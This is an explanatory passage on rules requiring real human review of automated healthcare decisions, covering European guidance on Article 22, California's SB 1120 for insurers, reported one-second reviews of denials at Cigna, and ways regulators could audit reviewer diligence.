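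European data protection authorities have also said what counts as human involvement under Article 22. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data, so a token review is not enough. Of the rules discussed here, this interpretation depends most on what the reviewer does. But it matters mainly when someone complains, and a patient may never learn that a score was involved.

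### California's rule for insurers

California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, applies when a health insurer uses software to judge whether care is medically necessary. Only a licensed physician or another qualified professional may deny, delay or change care on those grounds, and they must first consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The software may not base its assessment solely on data about groups of patients.

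The rule restricts automatic denials of care but not automatic approvals. This is sensible because a wrong denial can leave a sick person without treatment, while a wrong approval costs money. The same idea could guide autonomous diagnosis more widely. For example, software might be allowed to order a harmless extra test by itself, but not to cancel a test that a doctor had requested.

The law lists what the reviewer must consider, so a signature alone does not satisfy it. But it sets no minimum time for a review and does not forbid targets like the one alleged in the nH Predict case. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna, another American insurer, had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each of more than 300,000 denials over two months. Cigna disputed the report. If the figure is right, the doctors formally responsible for these denials did not have time to open each patient's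 file.

A regulator could find out whether reviews are real by checking the insurer's records for how long each one took and whether the reviewer opened the patient's history. It could also insert cases with clearly wrong output and count how many the reviewers caught.
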